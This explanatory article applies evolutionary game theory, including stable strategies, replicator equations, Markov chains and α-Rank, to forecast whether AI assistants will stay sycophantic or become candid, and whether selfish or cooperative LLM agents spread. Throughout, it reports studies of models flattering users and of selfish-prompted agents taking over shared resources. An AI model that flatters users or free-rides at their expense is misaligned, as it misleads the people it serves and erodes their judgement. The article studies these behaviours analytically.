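# Using evolutionary stability analysis to forecast which AI behaviours persist under deployment

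## What does it mean to forecast AI behaviour from selection?

Evolutionary game theory is a branch of mathematics that describes populations whose members behave differently and whose more successful behaviours spread by copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces it to R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of why mammals have about as many males as females. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the field's central concept, the evolutionarily stable strategy, in the early 1970s. Economists and philosophers later took up the method because beliefs and customs, like genes, spread by copying. Some researchers now apply it to AI. They treat models, prompts or assistants as the population, and users' choices, market survival and further training as the processes that determine which members multiply.

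One way to forecast whether most AI assistants will flatter their users or speak candidly in five years is to extend the past trend in flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 102 language models from 17 companies. Each message came from a user who already leaned towards one choice, and the researchers counted the arguments for and against that choice in each reply. Every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones, but the imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. Extending this pattern predicts about as much flattery in five years as today, but it doesn't predict what would happen if companies changed how they charge for their assistants or how they train them.

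Another way is to ask experts. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers a related question, whether advice from a sycophantic chatbot would drive people with opposite leanings further apart, and 82.3% expected that it would. In the experiment, which had 1,500 participants, the chatbot instead drew the two groups' decisions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The experts' error is only a mild warning against relying on expert opinion here, because it concerned how flattery affects decisions rather than how common flattery will be.

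An evolutionary forecast starts from the mechanism of selection. The analyst lists the competing behaviours, estimates how well each does when the others are present, specifies how that success leads to copying, and works out what mix of behaviours results. The main attraction of this forecast is that it is conditional, so the analyst can recompute it if the success of the behaviours changes, but it is only as accurate as its inputs.

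### Types, payoffs and the conditions for selection

A type, or strategy, is any behaviour, prompt, policy or model that someone can copy and whose share of the population the analyst tracks. Its payoff is what it earns in the modelled situation, such as revenue, user satisfaction or reward in training. Its fitness is the rate at which it gains copies. Mutation is any process that introduces a type other than the one being copied. With AI, this includes engineers deliberately redesigning a product.

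Analysts usually assume that fitness rises with payoff. For animals this assumption needs little justification, as Maynard Smith (1974) pointed out in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, because the payoffs in an animal contest are by definition contributions to reproductive success. For AI the assumption has to be argued for, because satisfying a user does not automatically produce another copy of the assistant.

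A behaviour's payoff also depends on what everyone else is doing. Knight, Palmer-Liyu and Hutton (2026), in *Discrete Event Population Updates*, give the example of students looking for a seat in a library with several floors. Starting at the bottom works well as long as most students start at the top. A fixed ranking of behaviours from best to worst is therefore not enough to forecast which will persist, because the ranking can change as one of them spreads.

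Two studies give mixed evidence on whether flattery makes people want to use an AI again. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people on quarrels with friends, relatives and others. Compared with participants whose AI disapproved of what they had done, those whose AI took their side trusted it more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. The researchers think this creates an incentive for sycophancy to persist. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with one they instructed to flatter more. Participants found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

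These findings are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval, without a neutral reply, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount of flattery with a larger amount, mostly on economic decisions. If both results hold, the payoff rises with flattery up to roughly the present level and then falls. The choice of types therefore affects the forecast, since one that included only candid and flattering types would omit the heavy flatterer and could easily suggest that more flattery always does better.

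A payoff also includes only effects that the people doing the copying respond to. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the study by Cheng and colleagues, told Stanford (2026) that users know models flatter them but do not realise that the flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Users will not switch assistants because of a harm they do not notice, so that harm does not lower the flattering type's fitness.

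When does copying of this sort amount to selection? The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard answer. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- Variation: the members of the population differ.
- Differential propagation: the differences affect how many copies each member leaves.
- Heredity: the copies resemble their originals in the respects that matter.

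Where all three conditions hold, the population will change. Lewontin stressed how little this assumes. Heredity can be cultural rather than genetic, and nothing has to be scarce. Two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth undergo selection if one divides faster. Similarly, a candid assistant could gain users every month and still lose market share to a flattering one that gains them faster. In a 1985 version quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin called the three conditions necessary and sufficient. Researchers dispute how well AI development meets them. Even where it does, the conditions establish only that change will occur, and forecasting its direction requires knowing the payoffs.

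### Three routes of selection

Selection can act on AI behaviour through market survival, fine-tuning and imitation. These routes differ in what is copied, who or what copies it, and how success is measured.

In a market, unprofitable systems disappear and their replacements imitate profitable ones. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small version of this, in which twenty agents answered arithmetic questions for simulated money. The agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. When an agent went bankrupt, a program replaced it with a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The program stands in for firms, or their customers, who drop what fails and try variants of what works. Nobody told the agents how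 the market paid or that they could go bankrupt, so prompts spread without any agent trying to spread them.

Fine-tuning is further training that a developer gives a model which has already learned from a large body of text. The training algorithm strengthens tendencies that earn high scores from human raters, or from a program that imitates their judgements, and weakens others. This can favour flattery. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts an analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But raters' preferences may not be the main source of the behaviour. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy in several open models at successive stages of training. Most of it appeared during the initial training on text and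 during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Training on people's preferences played a secondary part. A forecaster who attributed today's flattery entirely to selection by raters would overlook how much of it was present before that selection began.

The third route is imitation. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a language model and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. From time to time, a user compared results with a random peer, and the better the peer had done, the more likely the user was to adopt the peer's combination of model and attitude. That combination is the type, the user is the copier, and success is the assistant's payoff. Users could not see the detailed strategy a peer's assistant followed, so they copied only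 the model and attitude and got whatever behaviour came with them. Developers can also be imitators, when one company adopts the training methods or house style of a more successful rival.

A behaviour may do well on one selection route and badly on another. Raters who judge an answer in a minute may reward agreement that would drive away a customer who acted on the answer and was harmed by the mistake. Forecasters therefore have to specify the route before they can interpret the payoffs.

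### Evolutionarily stable strategies

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) tried to explain why male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, although a male that bit would presumably win. The usual explanation was that restraint benefits the species. Maynard Smith and Price instead considered only the benefit to each individual, and looked for a way of fighting that would persist because no rare mutant that fought differently could do better.

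Write E(A, B) for the average payoff to a player of A who meets a player of B. A strategy I is evolutionarily stable if two conditions hold for every other strategy J:

1. E(I, I) is at least as large as E(J, I). When nearly everyone plays I, a newcomer playing J does no better than the residents.
2. If those two payoffs are equal, E(I, J) is larger than E(J, J). A newcomer that ties with the residents does worse than they do once it starts to meet its own kind.

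The hawk-dove game is the standard illustration. Two animals meet over a resource that adds V to fitness. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury lowers its fitness by C. A dove retreats from a hawk and shares with another dove. If V is 4 and C is 10, two hawks that meet each have an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, which averages to −3.

| Payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove |
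|---|---|---|
| a hawk | −3 | 4 |
| a dove | 0 | 2 |

Neither pure strategy is stable. A lone hawk among doves earns 4 while the doves earn 2 from each other, so hawks spread. A lone dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks earn −3 from each other, so doves spread too. Hawks and doves do equally well when the share of hawks is V/C, here 40%. A hawk then earns 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a dove earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

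The mixed strategy of playing hawk 40% of the time is stable. A newcomer earns 1.2 against a resident using this strategy, the same as residents earn against each other, so the first condition gives a tie and stability depends on the second. Against a newcomer that plays hawk with any other probability q, the resident earns 5 × (0.4 − q)² more than the newcomer earns against itself, which is always positive. Maynard Smith noted that a stable mixture can take two forms: every individual may vary its behaviour, or the population may contain fixed types in the right proportions. In both forms, members average 1.2 per contest, compared with 2 in a population of doves, so stability does not guarantee a good outcome.

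Maynard Smith and Price's own computer simulation shows why the second condition matters. They simulated contests among five fighting styles and concluded that one of them, Retaliator, was evolutionarily stable. Retaliator fights by the conventions unless attacked, and then hits back. Another type, Mouse, never fights dangerously. In a population of Retaliators, Mouse earns 29.0, exactly as much as they do. Against a Mouse, both types also earn 29.0. Because of these ties, Retaliator does not strictly meet the definition, and nothing stops Mouse from increasing by chance. Once Mouse passes 7% of the population, a more aggressive type that launches occasional test attacks replaces Retaliator as the most common.

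Much of the work on AI uses games about cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so it is the only evolutionarily stable strategy of the one-shot game, although everyone would be better off if all cooperated.

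The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Each player either keeps one unit or contributes it to a pot, which is multiplied by some factor and divided equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. Willis and colleagues double the pot. In a group of four, everyone ends with 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but a single free-rider ends with 2.5 while the three contributors get 1.5 each. In a group of 64, a player gets back only 1/32 of their own contribution. Their example from deployment is a shared online service that slows down for everyone when too many AI assistants use it aggressively.

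Some games have no stable strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, each choice loses to another, and even an equal mixture of all three fails the second condition for stability. Maynard Smith reports a simulation in which a population with three strategies cycled without ever settling.

### Stable, common and reachable

An evolutionarily stable strategy is a behaviour that, once nearly all AI systems in a population have it, resists invasion by small numbers of the rivals on the analyst's list. Stability alone does not show that the behaviour will be common in the long run, or that the present population can reach it.

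A behaviour can be common without being evolutionarily stable. In the hawk-dove game, always playing hawk fails the stability test, yet hawks can make up 40% of the population indefinitely. An analyst who reported only that "hawk is not an evolutionarily stable strategy" would leave readers expecting a peaceful population. Conversely, a stable state will be rare over long periods if it is easy to leave and hard to enter. Populations sometimes leave even stable states when new types keep arriving and chance plays a part.

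Maynard Smith pointed out in 1974 that a game can have several stable strategies, and that the initial mix decides which of them the population reaches. Imagine AI agents that trade with one another and are either open or guarded with information. Two open agents earn 3 each. A guarded agent earns 2 whoever it meets, and an open agent that meets a guarded one earns nothing. Both types are evolutionarily stable, because a rare guarded agent among open ones earns 2 while they earn 3, and a rare open agent among guarded ones earns 0 while they earn 2. Open agents earn more than guarded ones only when they make up more than two thirds of the population. If nearly all agents are guarded today, a few open newcomers will die out, even though everyone would earn more in an open population. For the question about flattery, the initial mix is lopsided, since all 102 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's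 comparison favoured the user's side. A strongly candid assistant might persist once common, but it would first have to spread while rare among flatterers.

A behaviour can also spread easily but fail to persist. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models people who use no AI, people who use it to complement their own work, and people who let it substitute for their work. Both kinds of AI use do better than using none, but substitution can invade a population of complementary users. An observer who saw complementary use spreading among non-users would be right to expect it to keep spreading, but wrong to expect it to last once substitution appeared.

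Willis and colleagues call their analysis "structural rather than predictive", meaning that it identifies the states that imitation moves a population towards, but not how long a real deployment would take to reach them. They ran each simulation for 2,000 generations, but a generation is one round of play and imitation, with no fixed length in months or years. To say anything about assistants in five years, a forecaster would also need to know how often users switch and developers retrain.

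## How do replicator dynamics and small-mutation Markov chains turn payoffs into a forecast?

Researchers have two standard methods for calculating how a population changes as its members copy one another. Replicator dynamics is a differential equation that gives the outcome from a particular starting mix of types, assuming the population is so large that luck averages out. A small-mutation Markov chain covers a finite population in which luck matters and new types rarely appear. It gives the long-run share of time the population spends in each state where every member has the same type.

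An invented market shows how both work. Suppose 100 users each have an AI assistant, either candid or flattering, and the assistants trade information on their users' behalf. The payoffs are those of the open and guarded agents in the earlier trading example:

| Payoff to | against a candid assistant | against a flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| a candid assistant | 3 | 0 |
| a flattering assistant | 2 | 2 |

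### The replicator equation

The replicator equation gives the speed at which each type's share changes:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that has type i, πᵢ is that type's average payoff in the present mix, and π̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. The difference in brackets means that types with above-average payoffs gain share and those with below-average payoffs lose it. It is multiplied by xᵢ because types spread by being copied. With the same advantage, a type held by 20% of users gains share twice as fast as one held by 10%, and a type that nobody has stays at zero. The equation can therefore describe competition among existing behaviours, but it can't forecast the arrival of a new one.

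*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) describes two processes that lead to this equation. In the biological process, individuals reproduce at a rate proportional to their fitness. In the cultural process, people imitate those who do better, with a probability proportional to the payoff they expect to gain. The cultural process is the more natural model of users who switch assistants.

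In the example, let x be the candid share. A candid assistant earns 3x on average and a flattering one earns 2, so the population average is 3x² + 2(1 − x). Subtracting this average from 3x leaves (1 − x)(3x − 2), and the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3x − 2)

A fixed point is a mix at which nothing changes. This equation has three, at x = 0, x = 1 and x = 2/3. A fixed point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. At a candid share of 0.7, candid assistants earn 2.1 against the flatterers' 2, so their share rises further. At 0.6 they earn 1.8 and their share falls. The population therefore moves away from 2/3 in both directions, so that point is unstable. The two uniform populations, at x = 0 and x = 1, are stable, as in the trading example. The same test in calculus uses the slope of the equation's right-hand side, where a negative slope at a fixed point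 means that small disturbances shrink. The slope is −2 at x = 0, −1 at x = 1 and +2/3 at x = 2/3.

The forecast therefore depends on the starting mix. If more than two thirds of assistants start out candid, all of them end up candid, and if fewer do, all end up flattering.

Traulsen and Hauert distinguish four patterns that two types can produce. The example above shows bistability. The prisoner's dilemma shows dominance, because defection takes over from any mixed start. The hawk-dove game shows coexistence, and the 40% share of hawks found earlier is a stable fixed point. The fourth pattern is neutrality, where the two types always earn the same payoff and every mix is a fixed point.

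With two types, the stability of a uniform population under this equation matches the definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy. When nearly everyone is candid, the payoff gap between the types is almost exactly E(candid, candid) − E(flattering, candid). If that gap is positive, rare flatterers decline, and the first condition for evolutionary stability holds strictly. If it is zero, the outcome depends on the few encounters with flatterers, where the gap is E(candid, flattering) − E(flattering, flattering), which is the quantity in the second condition. With three or more types, every evolutionarily stable strategy is still a stable fixed point, but some stable fixed points are not evolutionarily stable strategies. Traulsen and Hauert note that the shares can also follow closed loops or move chaotically, in which case there is no final mix to forecast.

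### Copying in a finite population

With 100 users, luck can carry a type across a threshold that the replicator equation treats as impassable. A model of a finite population therefore needs a rule for individual acts of copying. The most common is the Fermi rule, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took from statistical physics. Two users are drawn at random, and the first adopts the second's type with probability

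p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(peer's payoff − own payoff)))

The selection strength β sets how much payoffs affect copying. If a peer earns 2 more than a user, the chance that the user copies the peer is 50.5% when β is 0.01, 55% when β is 0.1 and 88% when β is 1. When β is 0, the chance is 50% whatever the peer earns. Users sometimes copy a peer who is doing worse, and in a small population these mistakes can accumulate.

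Traulsen and colleagues showed that the average change in x under the Fermi rule is x(1 − x) multiplied by the hyperbolic tangent of half of β times the payoff gap. Random fluctuations shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the population size. In a very large population with a small β, the Fermi rule therefore approximates the replicator equation, with β setting the speed.

Without mutation, the 100 users must eventually all have the same type. The fixation probability is the chance that a single newcomer's type ends up with everyone. To calculate it for a candid newcomer, let j be the number of candid users and let φⱼ be the chance of a complete candid takeover from there. In one step j rises by one, falls by one or stays the same, so φⱼ is a weighted average of the chances at the neighbouring numbers. This means that each increase in φ is a fixed multiple of the one before:

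φⱼ₊₁ − φⱼ = γⱼ(φⱼ − φⱼ₋₁)

The multiple γⱼ is the probability of losing a candid user divided by the probability of gaining one. Because φ starts at 0 with no candid users and reaches 1 with 100, all the increases must add up to 1. The first increase is the fixation probability itself, written ρ, so

ρ(candid) = 1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ₉₉)

If payoffs make no difference, every γⱼ is 1 and the newcomer's chance is 1 in 100. This neutral value is the usual benchmark for whether selection helps or hinders a newcomer.

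Under the Fermi rule, γⱼ = e^(−β × gap), where the gap is the candid payoff minus the flattering payoff when j of the 100 assistants are candid. An assistant doesn't deal with itself, so each candid assistant meets j − 1 candid ones among the other 99, and the gap is 3(j − 1)/99 − 2.

The last increase in φ is the chance that a lone flatterer takes over from 99 candid users. It equals the first increase multiplied by γ₁γ₂⋯γ₉₉, so the ratio of the two fixation probabilities depends only on the sum of the gaps. As j runs from 1 to 99, the terms j − 1 add up to 4,851, and the sum is 3 × 4,851/99 − 2 × 99 = 147 − 198 = −51. For any two types C and F in a population of N, the same steps give

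ln(ρ(C)/ρ(F)) = β × [(E(C, C) − E(F, F))(N − 2) + (E(C, F) − E(F, C))N] / 2

With the candid and flattering payoffs this is β × [(3 − 2)(98) + (0 − 2)(100)]/2, or −51β.

### Long-run shares when new types are rare

If new types keep arriving, any type that takes over can later be replaced. In the small-mutation limit, new types arrive so rarely that each one takes over the population or dies out before the next appears. The population is therefore almost always uniform, and the analyst only needs to track its jumps from one uniform state to another. These jumps form a Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

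Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, set out the usual recipe. With q types, the chance of jumping from "everyone has i" to "everyone has j" is the fixation probability of a single j among i, divided by q − 1 because the newcomer is equally likely to be any of the other types. With two types the transition matrix is:

| From | to all candid | to all flattering |
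|---|---|---|
| all candid | 1 − ρ(flattering) | ρ(flattering) |
| all flattering | ρ(candid) | 1 − ρ(candid) |

The stationary distribution is the share of time the population spends in each state over the long run. With two states, jumps from candid to flattering must be as frequent as jumps back, so the population spends a fraction ρ(candid)/(ρ(candid) + ρ(flattering)) of its time all-candid. With more types, the analyst solves a set of linear equations, one for each state.

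Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that this shortcut is valid for any copying process in which, without mutation, absent types stay absent and the population always becomes uniform. With mutation, single mutants arrive at a rate proportional to a small parameter ε, and simultaneous mutants are much rarer. As ε shrinks to zero, the long-run distribution of the whole process converges to that of a small chain on the uniform states, provided this chain has a single stationary distribution. Its probability of jumping from i to j is the relative rate at which j mutants arise among i, multiplied by the fixation probability. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, gave another proof and extended the result to a wider class of processes.

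Ogbo and colleagues studied eight strategies in a population of 100. There are about 26 billion possible mixes of strategies in that population, and the theorem reduces these to eight states.

The chain's forecast holds only in the limit of rare mutation, and for types that coexist, that limit can be far from anything an observer would see. For the hawk-dove game with 100 animals and β at 0.1, the formula gives a log ratio of −4.5, so the chain assigns 98.9% of the time to an all-dove population, whereas the replicator equation predicts a steady 40% hawks. The chain is right if mutation is so rare that hawks have time to die out by chance before another mutant arrives. But Traulsen and Hauert show that the time this takes grows exponentially with population size and selection strength, so in a large population hawks practically never die out. An analyst should therefore check whether the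 types coexist before relying on the chain.

Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, used both methods to study a game in which two players take turns to claim or pass on a growing prize. In their Markov chain, two ways of reasoning could each invade the other. They then ran the replicator equation on the most common types and found a stable mix of 60% and 40%.

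### How much the result depends on selection strength

In the long run, a population of candid and flattering assistants spends a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−51β)) of its time made up entirely of flattering assistants. The fixation probabilities are calculated from the full sum.

| β | a candid newcomer takes over | a flattering newcomer takes over | time spent all-flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 36,000 | 1 in 218 | 99.4% |
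| 0.01 | 1 in 168 | 1 in 101 | 62% |
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 50% |

The payoffs are the same in every row, yet candour almost never prevails if β is 0.1 and prevails more than a third of the time if β is 0.01. We can't tell from the payoff table which value to use, because β describes how strongly users respond to payoffs.

The all-flattering state is the more common one for any positive β, because −51β is then always negative. Only the size of the difference depends on β. Traulsen and Hauert give a general rule for large populations under the Fermi rule. When two types are both stable, the population spends more time with the one that wins from more than half of the starting mixes. Flattery wins from two thirds of them. The rule also gives a conditional forecast that doesn't require a value for β. If a change in the market raised what two candid assistants earn together from 3 to just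 above 4, the threshold would fall below one half and candour would become the more common state.

With more than two types, even the qualitative result can change with β. Saponara and colleagues calibrated their model to experiments with human players and estimated β at 0.063. At that value, no way of reasoning could resist all the others, but above 0.4, one optimistic way of reasoning took over the whole population. When behavioural data are available, β can be estimated from them, as here. For AI assistants, the corresponding data would record how often users switch when a friend's assistant serves the friend better. Many studies instead choose a value, as Ogbo and colleagues did when they set β at 0.1 to compare rewards with punishments.

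A value of β also has no meaning without the units of payoff. Counting payoffs in cents instead of dollars, for instance, has the same effect as multiplying β by 100. Traulsen and colleagues add up a player's payoffs from all encounters, whereas the calculation above averages them. With 100 users, each total covers 99 encounters, so a β of 0.01 applied to totals has the same effect as a β of 0.99 applied to averages. Switching to totals at that β would raise the 62% in the table to practically 100%. A β from another study therefore applies only if that study measured payoffs in the same way.

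The stationary distribution may not be the right quantity for a five-year forecast, because its long-run shares describe a period that includes many switches between flattery and candour, which could be far longer than the forecast period. Suppose that all assistants now flatter, and that one candid assistant appears each month and either takes over or vanishes within that month. If β is 0.1, candour has about a 0.2% chance of taking over within five years, and the average wait is nearly 3,000 years. If β is 0.01, the chance is about 30% and the average wait is 14 years.

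### What a forecaster has to supply

Neither method produces a forecast from payoffs alone. The full list of inputs is longer:

- The types, since leaving one out can change the forecast.
- The payoff of each type against each other type. Where no formula exists, a simulation can supply them. Knight and colleagues estimated how well different ways of queueing work from a running simulation of the queue, and updated the population during the same run. This was tens of times faster than running a fresh set of simulations for every mix.
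- The population size. In the candid and flattering example the log ratio is −β(N + 2)/2, so a β of 0.01 gives 62% flattery with 100 users but 99.3% with 1,000. The replicator equation avoids this input by assuming an infinite population.
- The copying rule and its selection strength. Kehagias (2025), in *Markov Chains of Evolutionary Games with a Small Number of Players*, compared several rules for 15 players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When players copied only the best performers, the population could come to rest only in uniform states. Other rules added many further resting points.
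- Mutation, meaning how often each new type appears and which types produce it. With β at 0.01, candour becomes the more common state, at 55% of the time, if candid newcomers appear twice as often as flattering ones. With β at 0.1 they would have to appear more than 164 times as often.
- Who meets whom. Both methods as described here assume that everyone is equally likely to meet and copy everyone else. In a model of competing AI developers, *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* instead places them on a network where each plays against and copies only its neighbours. The modeller then has to decide whether a well-connected developer's payoffs should be added up or averaged.

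An example from Fudenberg and Imhof shows how much population size and mutation can matter. They took three types, each evolutionarily stable, and used a copying process in which individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoff. They calculated the long-run shares for two population sizes, first with all mutations at the same rate and then with mutation away from type 2 a hundred times rarer.

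| Population | Mutation | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | equal rates | 71.6% | 6.1% | 22.3% |
| 50 | equal rates | 8.2% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| 10 | type 2 rarely mutates | 10.1% | 86.7% | 3.2% |
| 50 | type 2 rarely mutates | 8.2% | 0.4% | 91.4% |

Each type is the most common in at least one row, although the payoffs are the same throughout. For AI assistants, a type that rarely mutates might be a behaviour that developers seldom revise. Mutating rarely is enough to make type 2 the most common in the population of 10, but it makes almost no difference in the population of 50, because type 3's payoff advantage outweighs it.

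The copying rule is also open to doubt. *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, a review of the field, reports that some researchers have concluded from behavioural experiments that people imitate one another quite differently from how the models assume. In those experiments, cooperation did not increase as the models predicted. The Fermi rule is popular partly because it leads to short formulas, which is not evidence that AI users follow it.

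### α-Rank: using the chain to rank AI agents

AI researchers adopted the small-mutation chain early on for a different purpose, to rank trained agents by how well they play games. Ranking is difficult because agents can beat one another in a circle, as rock, paper and scissors do. The Elo system used in chess gives each player a single number, so it cannot represent such a circle. Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, can represent it but are generally very hard to compute.

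Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, proposed treating the agents as types in an evolving population. Their method first fills a payoff table from matches between the agents, such as the win rates of different versions of the Go program AlphaGo. Each role in the game then gets its own population, in which everyone uses the same agent until a mutant appears. The Fermi rule, with the selection strength now called α, determines the mutant's fixation probability. Because members of one population play only against the other populations, a mutant's payoff advantage Δ stays constant as it spreads. In a population of m the long sum therefore shrinks to

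ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

The method ranks combinations of agents by their probability in the Markov chain's stationary distribution. In rock-paper-scissors, each choice has a probability of one third. Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the method to AlphaGo, its successor AlphaZero, simulated football players and poker agents.

α-Rank deals with the unknown selection strength, α, by raising it step by step until the ranking stops changing. This is reasonable for a ranking, where α is only a setting of the method, but a forecast depends on how strongly users actually respond to payoffs, and assuming a very strong response could give the wrong answer.

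α-Rank also leaves out something that matters in the candid and flattering example. In its version for a single population, the method compares only what the two types earn when they meet each other, which is 0 for the candid assistant and 2 for the flatterer. What two candid assistants earn together doesn't enter the calculation. If that payoff rose from 3 to 300, the threshold in the replicator equation would fall from two thirds to below 1%, but α-Rank would still put flattery first. The omission does little harm in a contest such as Go, where two copies of the same program simply share the wins between them. For behaviours that pay off only when others share them, it removes the main reason they might persist.

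*OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games, included α-Rank. The number of states grows quickly as players are added. Ten players who each choose among ten agents have 10 billion possible combinations, so *α^α-Rank* (2019) used stochastic optimisation to handle larger cases. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applied α-Rank to games that unfold over time. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) applied it to a tournament of language-model agents and interpreted each agent's score as the share of time an evolving population would spend with that agent.

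Google DeepMind, which developed the original version of α-Rank, was still using it in September 2026. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had language models write search algorithms for playing games and compared them with 15 established methods. They used α-Rank to rank the algorithms in each of more than 400 games, then combined the rankings with a voting method. The new algorithms outranked the standard reference method in 65.2% of the 50 games used to develop them and in 70.4% of 360 computer-generated ones.

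The theoretical case for α-Rank has weakened. Omidshafiei and colleagues had justified its Markov chain as an approximation to the long-run behaviour of the replicator equation. When α is very large, the chain settles in sink equilibria, groups of strategy combinations that players never leave if they switch only to better replies. Researchers conjectured that each sink equilibrium corresponds to exactly one attractor of the replicator equation, meaning a smallest set of mixes that draws in all nearby ones. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) disproved this with a two-player game that has two sink equilibria but only one attractor. Every attractor still contains at least one sink equilibrium, and the exact match holds for some classes of games, including zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Most of the games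 α-Rank was built for are zero-sum. A market in which candid assistants gain from one another's candour is not zero-sum, so a forecaster there cannot assume that the two methods will give the same number of long-run outcomes.

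## Which behaviours spread when users copy the assistants that pay best?

In simulations where users copy peers with higher payoffs, selfish assistants take over when many assistants share a resource, while cooperative ones often survive in small groups. The most detailed evidence comes from Willis and colleagues, who simulated 512 users, each choosing a language model and an attitude, either Collective or Selfish.

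The researchers used three small models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. They gave each model the rules of a game and asked for a strategy in plain language. Their prompts used words such as "altruistic" for the Collective attitude and "opportunistic" for the Selfish one. The same model then turned its strategy into a Python program. Each model wrote 512 programs per attitude for each of three games, 9,216 in all. The programs can react to other players' earlier moves, but they run without further input from the model, so simulating large groups takes little compute.

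Each game lasts 20 rounds, and players learn only how many others cooperated in the previous round:

- In the public goods game, players keep a unit or contribute it to a pot that doubles.
- In the collective-risk game, players keep a unit or spend it on preventing a disaster. If at least half of them pay, everyone receives 2 units, including those who paid nothing.
- In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock such as a forest. If all harvest moderately, they take half and it grows back. If all harvest intensively, they take everything and it never recovers.

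In each generation, users play four games in random groups of 4 or, in separate runs, 64. They then copy one another's model and attitude under the Fermi rule, with β at 1. Occasional random changes keep all six combinations of model and attitude available. Because the researchers rescaled payoffs to run from 0 to 1, a user copies someone with the largest possible payoff advantage only 73% of the time, compared with 50% for someone with an equal payoff.

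The results below are averages over 100 runs, taken from the last 100 of each run's 2,000 generations. Welfare efficiency is the users' total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
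| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

If payoffs had no influence on copying, about half the users would be Collective. Compared with that baseline, the Selfish attitude gained ground everywhere except in small groups playing the common-pool game. In groups of 64, Selfish GPT was the most common type in the public goods game (65% of users) and the collective-risk game (80%), while Selfish Claude was the most common in the common-pool game (38%).

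### Why small groups protect cooperation

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains the difference. When groups are small, some by chance contain only Collective users. If those groups do much better than the rest, other users copy their members, even though Collective users earn less than Selfish users within mixed groups.

This can't work if Collective programs always contribute. In a random group of 4, a contributor and a free-rider can expect the same contributions from the other three players. A contributed unit returns only half a unit to the player who gave it, so the contributor earns 0.5 less per round on average, however many contributors there are.

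It can work if the programs react to one another. Suppose a conditional contributor pays in the first round and continues only while everyone else does, a rule close to that of Gemini's typical Collective program. Compared with free-riding, this costs 0.5 units in the first round. In a group with no free-riders, it then earns an extra unit in each of the remaining 19 rounds. If conditional contributors make up a share x of the population, the chance that the other three players are all of this type is x³. Their average advantage over free-riders is therefore

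19x³ − 0.5

which is positive once x exceeds about 30%. In a group of 64, the first round costs 0.97 units and all 63 other players must be conditional contributors, so the advantage is 19x⁶³ − 0.97. That is positive only when x exceeds about 95%. A population that starts out evenly split would move towards cooperation in groups of 4 and towards free-riding in groups of 64. Real Collective programs are more varied than this, and those of Claude and GPT usually tolerate some free-riding, but the calculation shows why group size matters so much.

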